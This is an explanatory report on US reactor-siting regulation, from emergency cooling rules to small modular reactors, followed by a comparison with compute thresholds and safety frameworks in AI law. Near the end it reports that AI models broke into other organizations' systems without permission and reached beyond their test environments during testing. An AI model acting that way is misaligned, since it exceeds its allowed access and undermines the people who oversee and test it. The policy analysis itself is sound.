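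The rule kept the limit on hydrogen at 1 percent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. It also required that the core stay in a shape that water could cool, and that cooling continue for as long as necessary. Companies had to add 20 percent to the standard estimate of decay heat in their calculations.

This standard was more precise than "reasonable assurance", and an applicant could show by calculation that a plant met it. But the calculations still depended on computer models that nobody had checked against a loss of coolant in a working reactor.

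### The 3,800-megawatt limit

The AEC also limited the size of new reactors directly, announcing in March 1973 that it would accept new applications only up to a maximum power. The AEC's *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), published in May, set the limit at 3,800 MWt, about 1,300 MWe. The limit was to remain until engineers had "sufficient experience" with designing, building and running the larger plants.

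In December the Atomic Energy Commission (1973) extended the limit to all types of power reactor and said companies should not apply to build anything larger until at least January 1, 1979. Before accepting such applications, it would review the operating history of large plants and give two years' notice. Because power measurements can be inaccurate, applicants had to show that accidents would be manageable at 2 percent above the licensed level, or 3,876 MWt for the largest plants.

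The AEC set the limit partly for safety and partly because every increase in size brought design changes, which took up reviewers' time and made it harder to standardize plants. The document was officially a regulatory guide, which companies did not have to follow. But the commissioners had already announced that the AEC would refuse to review larger plants, so the limit was firm in practice.

The AEC had considered something similar in 1965, when its staff proposed keeping large reactors out of cities for about ten years. The 1973 limit applied everywhere, but it came after most of the growth in size had happened. The first 1,100 MWe plants, which produced about 3,300 MWt, were only starting up. The limit stopped companies from going beyond the sizes they had already ordered, but they could still order a reactor 15 percent more powerful than those first plants without waiting to see how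 the plants performed.

The limit's effect is hard to judge because American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before it could expire. *Regulatory Guide*, a June 2007 withdrawal notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the industry had by then gained substantial experience with large plants. The NRC had already approved some designs above 3,800 MWt and allowed existing plants to raise their power case by case. The Grand Gulf reactor in Mississippi has been licensed for 4,408 MWt since 2012.

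### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Three later accidents tested the safeguards in different ways. The release figures below come from the presidential commission on Three Mile Island and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. The amounts of iodine in the cores are estimated from the NRC's ratio of iodine-131 to thermal power.

| | Three Mile Island 2, 1979 | Chernobyl 4, 1986 | Fukushima Daiichi 1–3, 2011 |
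|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 2,770 MWt | 3,200 MWt | 6,140 MWt in all |
| Iodine-131 in the fuel | 74 million curies | 85 million curies | 164 million curies |
| Iodine-131 released | 13 to 17 curies | about 48 million curies | 2.7 to 13.5 million curies |
| Share of iodine-131 released | about 1 part in 5 million | a little over half | 2 to 8 percent |
| Caesium-137 released | almost none | about 2.3 million curies | 160,000 to 540,000 curies |

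At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how an indicator light wrongly showed the operators that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow. About half the core melted.

The containment held after the measures to prevent an accident had failed. About 20 tons of molten fuel fell to the bottom of the vessel but did not get through it, and the building withstood a sudden rise in pressure from burning hydrogen. Between 2.4 and 13 million curies of radioactive gas, mostly xenon, still escaped through other parts of the plant. Xenon does not collect in the body as iodine does, and the doses to neighbors were small. Most of the iodine stayed in the water or inside the buildings.

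This outcome was better than the ACRS had feared in 1966. But the operators restored cooling before the fuel could leave the vessel, so the accident did not show what a completely uncooled core would have done to the containment.

Chernobyl is less useful for judging American containments, because the Soviet reactor had no full containment building and a runaway chain reaction blew it apart within seconds. The graphite that slowed its neutrons then burned for days. A little over half the iodine-131 and about a third of the caesium-137 escaped. In 1948, Edward Teller's committee had assumed that half of all fission products would escape from an uncontained reactor. That estimate was close for iodine but too high for most of the solids, which largely stayed in the fuel.

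Fukushima came closest to what the ACRS had feared. An earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so the operators eventually lost cooling at all three reactors that had been running. The cores melted, and heat and pressure made the containments leak. Hydrogen escaped into the outer buildings and exploded. The molten fuel eroded the concrete but does not seem to have burned through the bottom of the containments. The committee had been right that a core melt could make the containment fail, although the radioactive material escaped by a different route from the one in the China syndrome.

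The containments at Fukushima used a General Electric design that condensed steam in a pool of water, which allowed the building to be small. In 1972, Hanauer recommended that the AEC stop accepting such designs. Joseph Hendrie, another senior AEC official, found the idea attractive but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power".

In the 1962 siting calculation, a containment leaking 0.1 percent a day would release about 71 curies of iodine-131 per thermal megawatt over the whole accident. For Three Mile Island 2, where the containment held, that would be about 200,000 curies, more than 10,000 times the actual release. For the three Fukushima reactors, where containment failed, it would be about 440,000 curies, and the actual release was 6 to 31 times as large. The calculation was therefore cautious only when the containment held. It also covered mainly iodine,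 which decays within months, but at Fukushima caesium kept many people out of their homes for years.

### Cost and benefit

Adjusted for inflation, American plants begun in the early 1970s cost roughly three times as much per kilowatt as those begun in 1966 and 1967. Many in the industry blamed stricter safety rules. In November 1966, Robert Richards of General Electric was already complaining about a "recent escalation of safeguard requirements", and he later said that manufacturers had to design safety systems instead of power plants.

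The emergency-cooling rule can explain only part of the rise in cost. The turnkey plants had sold for less than they cost to build, so comparing later costs with those early prices overstates the increase. Poor management, design changes during construction and, after 1979, new requirements prompted by Three Mile Island also raised costs.

A rough calculation shows why people could disagree about whether a single measure was worthwhile. Suppose a 1,000 MWe plant has to cut its power by 2 percent, runs 70 percent of the time and sells electricity at 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the price expected at Ravenswood. The owner loses about $860,000 in sales a year. If a core melt would cost the owner $1 billion, the power cut pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a melt by at least 1 in 1,200. The 1974 draft of WASH-1400 put the entire chance of an accident at only 1 in 17,000.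 But if the containment fails and damage to the public brings the total to $20 billion, lowering the chance by about 1 in 23,000 is enough.

Critics had a stronger case about which accidents the AEC chose to guard against. No commercial reactor has suffered the sudden, complete break of its largest pipe that Rockwell considered unrealistic. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak and became serious because of mistakes by the operators, whose training and instruments had received much less attention. But the accident also supports the case for emergency cooling, because the core would probably have survived if the operators had left the emergency pumps running at full flow.

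Some of the expense also came from learning about the problem late. In 1966 and 1967, the AEC had owners improve emergency cooling in plants already under construction, and in 1971 it ordered changes at plants already running. Adding pumps and pipes to a finished plant costs more than including them in the original design. LOFT finally broke a pipe in a working nuclear reactor in December 1978, when about 70 commercial reactors were operating in the United States. The core stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. In 1988 the NRC began to accept more realistic calculations of emergency cooling, which allowed some plants to raise their power.

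## Small reactors and the return to populated sites, 1975–2026

The AEC's staff had limited the population around large reactors without publishing a figure. The NRC, which took over in 1975, published one that year in Regulatory Guide 4.7, its advice to companies on choosing sites. The agency asked companies to look closely at alternatives if a site would have more than 500 people per square mile when the plant opened.

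### Five hundred people per square mile

The limit of 500 people per square mile is an average that has to hold at every distance. A company draws wider and wider circles around the reactor and divides the number of people in each circle by its area. The widest circle had a radius of 30 miles in 1975 and has a radius of 20 miles today. The limit allows about 1,600 people within one mile, 157,000 within ten and 628,000 within 20. A town of 20,000 in otherwise empty country has to be at least 3.6 miles away, because a circle must have that radius to cover 40 square miles and bring the average down to 500.

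Indian Point, one of the two sites in the staff's old benchmark, had 495 people per square mile within ten miles and 770 within four. The new number was therefore close to what the AEC had already accepted, though stricter near the plant. Edgar, the rejected site near Boston, had about 3,200 people per square mile within ten miles.

The population limit is still only advice in the current version of the guide, the NRC's *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024). The agency discourages sites "well in excess" of the limit, but a company can justify a somewhat denser site by showing, for example, that it has a lower earthquake risk or needs shorter power lines. Shorter lines were Con Edison's main argument for Ravenswood. The limit applies to the population at the time of approval and for about five years afterward. If a town later grows toward the plant, the emergency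 plan has to reflect the growth, but the NRC does not count it against the owner when it renews the license.

### Separating the site from the design

Under the 1962 criteria, an owner could shorten the required distances by adding sprays or filters, so a site's suitability depended on how well reviewers expected that equipment to work. In August 1979, five months after the accident at Three Mile Island, an NRC task force proposed changes aimed at making site approval "independent of plant design consideration", as quoted in a later NRC staff paper, *Options and Recommendation for Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors*. The task force also wanted population limits to take account of accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand.

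A fixed population limit protects people even if the safety analysis is wrong, but it gives a company that builds a safer reactor no wider choice of sites.

The commissioners considered this drawback when they revised Part 100 in December 1996. They expected the next generation of reactors to meet the agency's safety goals with an exclusion distance as short as 0.1 mile, and wrote that building one closer to a dense city than usual would pose a "very low risk to the populace". But they kept the preference for distance as part of defense in depth, the policy of having several layers of protection in case one fails. They were unwilling to give up a layer based on a calculation about reactors that nobody had yet operated.

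The revised rules cover applications made after January 10, 1997. They replaced the separate dose limits for the whole body and the thyroid with a single limit of 25 rem. The dose is now calculated by combining external radiation with the dose from inhaled material and weighting each organ by its sensitivity. At the exclusion boundary, the limit now applies to the worst two hours of an accident instead of the first two, which might be the safest in a plant whose fuel melts slowly.

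### Why small reactors reopened the question

American utilities ordered few reactors of any size in the following years. Interest then grew in small modular reactors, which range from a few megawatts to several hundred. Companies hope to build them largely in factories and install them at retiring coal plants, at manufacturing plants and in remote communities.

Both coal sites and remote communities can fail the density test. Some coal plants have large towns within 20 miles. A settlement with 2,000 people within a mile of its reactor would exceed the limit of 1,600, even if nobody else lived within a hundred miles.

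The first physical argument for treating these reactors differently is that their cores are smaller. A 50 MWe reactor holds about a twentieth of the fission products of a 1,000 MWe plant and gives off about a twentieth of the decay heat. Its core is also easier to cool.

Margaret Doane, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave the commissioners four choices. Doane (2020), in *Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors*, described them as follows:

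- keep the existing guide and judge unusual sites one by one
- shrink the 20-mile radius according to the reactor's power or its stock of radioactive material
- set the radius from the dose that accidents in the particular design would cause
- estimate the whole cost of an accident to society, including lost land, displaced people and cleanup

For the second choice, the staff assumed that the area an accident affects is proportional to the size of the release. If *D* is a reactor's possible release as a fraction of a large plant's, the 20-mile radius shrinks to

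r = 20 × √D

A reactor with 5 percent of a large plant's release gets a radius of 4.5 miles, which the staff raised to 5 to allow for uncertainty. Like the 1948 rule, this is a square-root rule, but it would have limited how many people could live inside the circle instead of keeping everyone out.

The power-based rule was simple and, in Doane's words, preserved the "independence between siting and design". But it ignored everything about a reactor except how much it could release. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the NRC, called the rule overly simplistic. If the agency had to change anything, the group preferred the fourth choice. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, wanted the third, which the ACRS found the most reasonable and Doane also recommended.

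The commissioners approved the dose-based approach in July 2022. *NRC approved a new approach that allows siting advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a two-to-one vote, with Christopher Hanson and David Wright in favor and Jeff Baran against. The decision moved away from the 1979 task force's aim, because two reactors of the same power could now have different population limits if their owners predicted different releases.

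### A radius that follows from a dose

The NRC put the new method in an appendix to Regulatory Guide 4.7 in February 2024. It is an option for small water-cooled reactors and for designs that use other coolants. The company goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the accidents that could happen, including some too unlikely for the plant's normal design requirements.
2. It estimates how much radioactive material each would release.
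3. It finds the distance at which a person would receive 1 rem over the 30 days after the release begins.
4. It doubles that distance and checks that the density stays at or below 500 people per square mile out to there.

For water-cooled reactors, the second step has to include severe accidents that threaten the containment. The new method is stricter on this point, because the 1962 calculation assumed that the containment would stay intact. The NRC also wants experimental support for the release estimates of some unusual designs, and it advises that "no single feature should be relied on exclusively".

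An example shows how much the second step matters. Suppose a severe accident at a 1,000 MWe plant would give a dose of 1 rem at ten miles, and that dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5, as in the AEC's 1962 method. A 50 MWe reactor that released a twentieth as much would give 1 rem at about 1.4 miles. If its fuel also held back nine-tenths of that release, the distance would fall to 0.3 mile.

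| Reactor and method | Radius for counting people | Area | Most people allowed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MWe, standard limit | 20 miles | 1,257 square miles | 628,000 |
| 50 MWe, power-based rule (not adopted) | 5 miles | 79 square miles | 39,000 |
| 50 MWe, dose-based rule | 2.7 miles | 23 square miles | 11,600 |
| 50 MWe with better fuel, dose-based rule | 0.6 mile | 1.1 square miles | 540 |

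Only people inside the circle are counted, so the smaller totals in the last column do not make the rule stricter. With the better fuel, a city could begin less than a mile away under this rule alone.

Doubling the distance gives some protection if the company underestimates the release. In this example, the release could be 2.8 times the estimate before the dose at the edge of the circle reached 1 rem. But if the fuel did not reduce the release at all, the release would be ten times the estimate, and the 1-rem distance would grow from 0.3 to 1.4 miles, well beyond the area the company had checked. The company would have checked five miles under the power-based rule, whatever it believed about its fuel.

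The example also covers only one reactor. Twelve such units on one site would hold more than half as much radioactive material as the large plant. One earthquake or flood might damage several of them, as at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after the same tsunami.

If no accident in the analysis would cause a dose of 1 rem beyond the site boundary, the density limit may not matter. The company still has to meet the population center distance, so the reactor could stand inside a town of up to about 25,000 people but not inside a larger one. For some designs, the low population zone might end at a fence a few hundred meters away. If it ended at 400 meters, the edge of a large city would have to be at least 533 meters from the reactor.

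### Emergency zones

The NRC also uses calculated doses to decide where authorities need emergency plans. Around a large plant, authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people within about 10 miles and to control food and water within about 50 miles. The NRC adopted these zones after the Three Mile Island accident.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative in which a small reactor's emergency zone covers the area where people could receive more than 1 rem within four days of a release and would need prompt protection planned in advance. If that area ends at the site boundary, the authorities do not need a dedicated radiological plan for the people outside. The emergency zone will usually be smaller than the circle for counting people, because the four-day dose is never more than the 30-day dose from the same release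 and the NRC does not double the distance for the zone.

The commissioners had voted three to one in December 2019 to approve the proposal for this rule. Beyond Nuclear International's *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (2020) reprints the comments of Baran, who voted against it. He pointed out that the agency had required emergency zones for 40 years.

In the 1960s, AEC staff opposed city reactors partly because the authorities could not evacuate millions of people in time. Under the new approach, a low dose estimate can permit a site closer to a city and also reduce the emergency planning there. Both protections then depend on the same estimate, and both may be too weak if it is wrong. The 1979 task force wanted to avoid this kind of dependence.

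### Part 53

In a 2019 law, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor. The older rules, Parts 50 and 52, assumed water cooling, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. The NRC (2026) announced the new rules, Part 53, on March 25, 2026, and they took effect on April 29. Companies can use them instead of Parts 50 and 52.

*Siting Requirements*, the online text of the regulation in the eCFR, still requires every site to have an exclusion area, a low population zone and a population center distance. It also retains the 25-rem limits and the preference for sparsely populated areas.

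Part 53 changes what happens when a site does not meet the population rules. The NRC can accept a site that would otherwise be too close to a town of more than about 25,000 people, or to a very dense center, after comparing the site's "societal risks" with its "societal benefits". The 25-rem limits still apply, but a reactor inside a large city is no longer ruled out.

The siting text contains no formula for this comparison and sets no level of risk that would rule out a site. In 2020 Doane warned that a broad assessment of societal risk would take a lot of work, and that the NRC might have to compare nuclear accidents with natural disasters and other sources of energy. The people who benefit may also live somewhere else. A reactor in Queens, for example, could supply cheaper power to a whole region, while its neighbors would bear most of the risk.

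But the comparison raises the question of why the reactor has to be in that place, which the AEC could ignore in the 1960s. A company using the Part 53 alternative has to show some benefit from its chosen site, though not necessarily the "compelling reasons" that the Supreme Court declined to require in the Fermi case.

The NRC expects to approve designs under Part 53 in 18 months or less. An official told Nuclear News that the cost of an application could fall by half or more (*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026).

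### The 2025 order and the proposals of 2026

President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, called for a smaller role for the ACRS and directed the NRC to revise all its regulations, including by focusing safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". As in 1962, someone will have to decide which accidents are credible. The NRC has proposed sorting accidents into categories by fixed numerical thresholds, which would at least make the choice visible.

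Two proposals would affect small reactors and their sites most. The first is Part 57, a licensing process for microreactors, which the NRC (2026) published on May 1. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) writes that it could shorten licensing to between 6 and 12 months and would let companies seek approval for whole fleets. Reactors would qualify by meeting entry criteria. The proposal states no maximum size, but the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it was meant for reactors of 100 MWe or less.

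A reactor of 100 MWe is small only by today's standards. In 1957, WASH-740 treated 100 to 200 MWe as the output of a large plant, and in 1959 Clifford Beck set the threshold for a large reactor at 100 MWt, about a third of Nieh's figure. The NRC notes that research reactors producing up to tens of megawatts of heat already operate in both sparsely and densely populated areas. That is useful evidence for the smallest microreactors, but less useful for a 100 MWe reactor, which would produce about 300 MWt, 15 times as much as the test reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

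The second proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came out on July 1, 2026. It would extend the comparison of societal risks and benefits to Part 100, so companies using the older licensing rules could also build at more densely populated sites. It would divide power reactors into two tiers and give the first tier less detailed siting requirements. The NRC has not yet written guidance for the risk-benefit comparison.

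The same proposal would, under certain conditions, let a company start construction as soon as the NRC formally accepts its application for review. The company could then spend enough before the NRC finishes reviewing the site to create the momentum that Justice Douglas warned about in the Fermi case.

Part 57 and the July package were both still proposals as of early December 2026. Public comments on Part 57 closed on June 15, and comments on the July package were due 45 days after publication. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* described the agency as nearly done proposing the rules that the order required, but the agency has barely begun to make them final.

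The NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies can now support an application with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors of the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). They have to identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

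### Credit before experience

Nieh defended the changes to Nuclear News, saying that when regulators wrote the older rules, "we did not know as much about the technology that we know today", and that they lacked modern tools for analyzing accidents. He described the reform as removing friction from outdated rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* argues that Congress has required the NRC to modernize its population limits, which the agency developed for large water-cooled reactors.

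The argument is strongest where it rests on size. A reactor with a twentieth of a larger reactor's fission products can release at most a twentieth as much, however badly its equipment fails. Requiring the same 20-mile circle around both makes little sense if the purpose is to limit the harm from an accident.

Replacing large reactors with small ones does not necessarily make nuclear power safer overall. Suppose 20 reactors of 50 MWe replace one of 1,000 MWe, and each is as likely to have an accident as the large one. An accident would be about 20 times as likely but would release a twentieth as much, so the average release per year would be the same. If the small reactors also stood closer to people, the average harm could rise. To improve overall safety, each small reactor would need a lower chance of an accident or would need to contain a larger share of its radioactive material when one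 happened.

Critics dispute the evidence for those two claims. Baran objected in 2022 that advanced reactors "do not have decades of operating experience", unlike existing water-cooled plants, in remarks quoted by Hogan Lovells. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told reporters that the NRC was "accepting on faith that these new reactors are going to be safer", according to Common Dreams. In comments on Part 57 published by the California Attorney General's Office, state attorneys general argue that the NRC would let each applicant choose its own design standards and would have few objective benchmarks for judging them.

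The dose-based method in Regulatory Guide 4.7 requires a company to analyze severe accidents, account for uncertainty and show that its plant does not depend on one safety feature, so "on faith" is too strong a description. Hanson also made his support in 2022 conditional on guidance about defense in depth and which major accidents to assume. But an analysis can include only the failures that somebody has thought of. The loose zirconium plate in the Fermi reactor and the blocked emergency water in the 1970 Idaho tests both surprised experts who had studied the designs for years.

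Companies could gain operating experience with small reactors quickly. If they ran 100 identical units, they would gain 100 reactor-years every year, and 30 years without a serious accident would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. They would find common defects much sooner, but all the units would share those defects, which is a reason to put the first ones where few people live.

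Today's siting rules do not require similar reactors to have run well elsewhere first, a condition the ACRS wanted for Newbold Island in 1969. A company can demonstrate a new safety feature by analysis, tests, experience or a combination, so the NRC could approve a reactor near a city before any other reactor of its kind has run for long.

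## Training-compute thresholds in AI rules

When governments began writing rules for advanced AI models in 2023, they had little experience with such models and few reliable tests of what the models could do. They wanted a number that a developer could work out early and an official could check. They chose training compute, a measure of size, as the AEC had chosen thermal power for reactors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

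### Counting the operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers divide text into tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word, and adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the adjustments takes about four more operations. The standard estimate is therefore

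C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* puts its training data at about 300 billion words, but OpenAI's own paper counts 300 billion tokens. Using OpenAI's figure,

C ≈ 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

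The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 32 times as high, and the American threshold of 10^26 is more than 300 times as high. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

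Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40 percent busy. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to reach a total of 10^25 in about two weeks and 10^26 in just under five months. The company can therefore predict before training starts whether a model will cross either threshold.

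### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then made. By June 2025, however, the research institute Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above it.

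The threshold is only a presumption, which a developer can contest, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer then has to:

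- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft

These duties began in August 2025. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking them. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a safety plan and a report on each model, but they do not need its approval to release a model. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model only after its release.

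### From the 2023 executive order to state laws

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans for training models above that threshold, how they protected the finished models, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not require approval for training or release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks its entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, as defunct.

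California adopted the same number in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one with that intention. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model by the time it is released, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

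Most of the safety duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

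SB 53 leaves the content of the plan largely to the company. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law firm ZwillGen lists some requirements that California dropped from an earlier bill, SB 1047, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. California may still go further. In November 2026, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*.

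New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version allowed fines ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

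That version, which legislators passed in 2025, also forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped this ban, which was the closest New York came to making safety a condition of release. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement before it can develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. But under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when the attorney general announced an enforcement unit.

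| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Notice | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to | None for training a model | Company registers and renews at least every two years |
| Testing | Required | As the large developer's own plan provides | As the large developer's own plan provides |
| Published safety plan | Not required by the Act | Large developers | Large developers |
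| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety approval before release | No | No | No |

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure can reveal a weak plan or show that a company broke its promises, but none of these laws lets an official block a release for insufficient evidence of safety.

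### Thresholds based on dangerous abilities

In the plans that California and New York require, a company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it adds safeguards. The largest developers already had such thresholds, which depend on how a trained model performs in tests rather than on its size.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for instance by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

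Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company sets its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, so that it has time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* long tied stronger safeguards to model abilities such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although it had not established that it had.

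Capability thresholds describe the danger much more directly than a count of operations. But a developer can apply them only after at least some training, and a test can miss an ability that a user later finds with a better prompt or additional software. The developer also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the policy. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to hold back any model whose safeguards it could not guarantee in advance. It committed instead to publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

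The state laws make these voluntary policies partly enforceable. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published plan, although a plan with fewer commitments gives fewer grounds for a fine. A developer that makes a material change to its plan must publish its reasons within 30 days.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

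- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

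The companies later agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline and release several models before anyone audits its controls.

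In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will check the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and so has a stake in the answer, but the question is a good one, because an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees may hesitate to report that the developer's controls have failed.

The accord covers a danger that rules about release can miss. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' computer systems without permission during testing. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using models internally, but a break-in during a test would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless it hurt someone, caused enormous damage or involved the model deceiving its own developer.

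### More ability from less training

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) attributes this to more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning.

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer in December 2026 could use a little under 10^24 FLOP to match a model that had needed 10^25 when the AI Act came into force in August 2024. More compute also does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier,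 although GPT-5 was stronger on most tests.

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and adjusts it to favor the methods that work. DeepSeek used this to turn the base model of DeepSeek-V3 into R1, which it released in January 2025. The extra training took about 5 percent as much chip time as the original training. R1 scored 80 percent on a difficult American mathematics competition, up from V3's 39 percent and about the same as OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. R1's total compute was still about a third of the European threshold.

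Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned an Alibaba model of about 7 billion parameters on some 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The small model scored 56 percent on the same competition, well above V3, although its own training had used less than 10^24 FLOP. A small model can become very good at competition mathematics and still know far less biology than a larger one, so this score doesn't mean that it was as capable as V3 overall.

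Regulators can count some of this hidden compute. A passage of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, the original model's compute also counts toward whether a distilled model is general-purpose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but do not mention the compute used to train a separate model whose answers the developer copied. New York's 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make, but the final version left them out.

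No count of training operations includes the computation people use when they run a finished model. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, raised a model's score on the same mathematics competition from 50 to 57 percent simply by making it reason for longer. Repeated attempts can help much more when a correct answer is easy to recognize. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system once in 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is

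1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An attacker with enough money could therefore get much more from the model than a brief test would suggest, with no change in its training compute.

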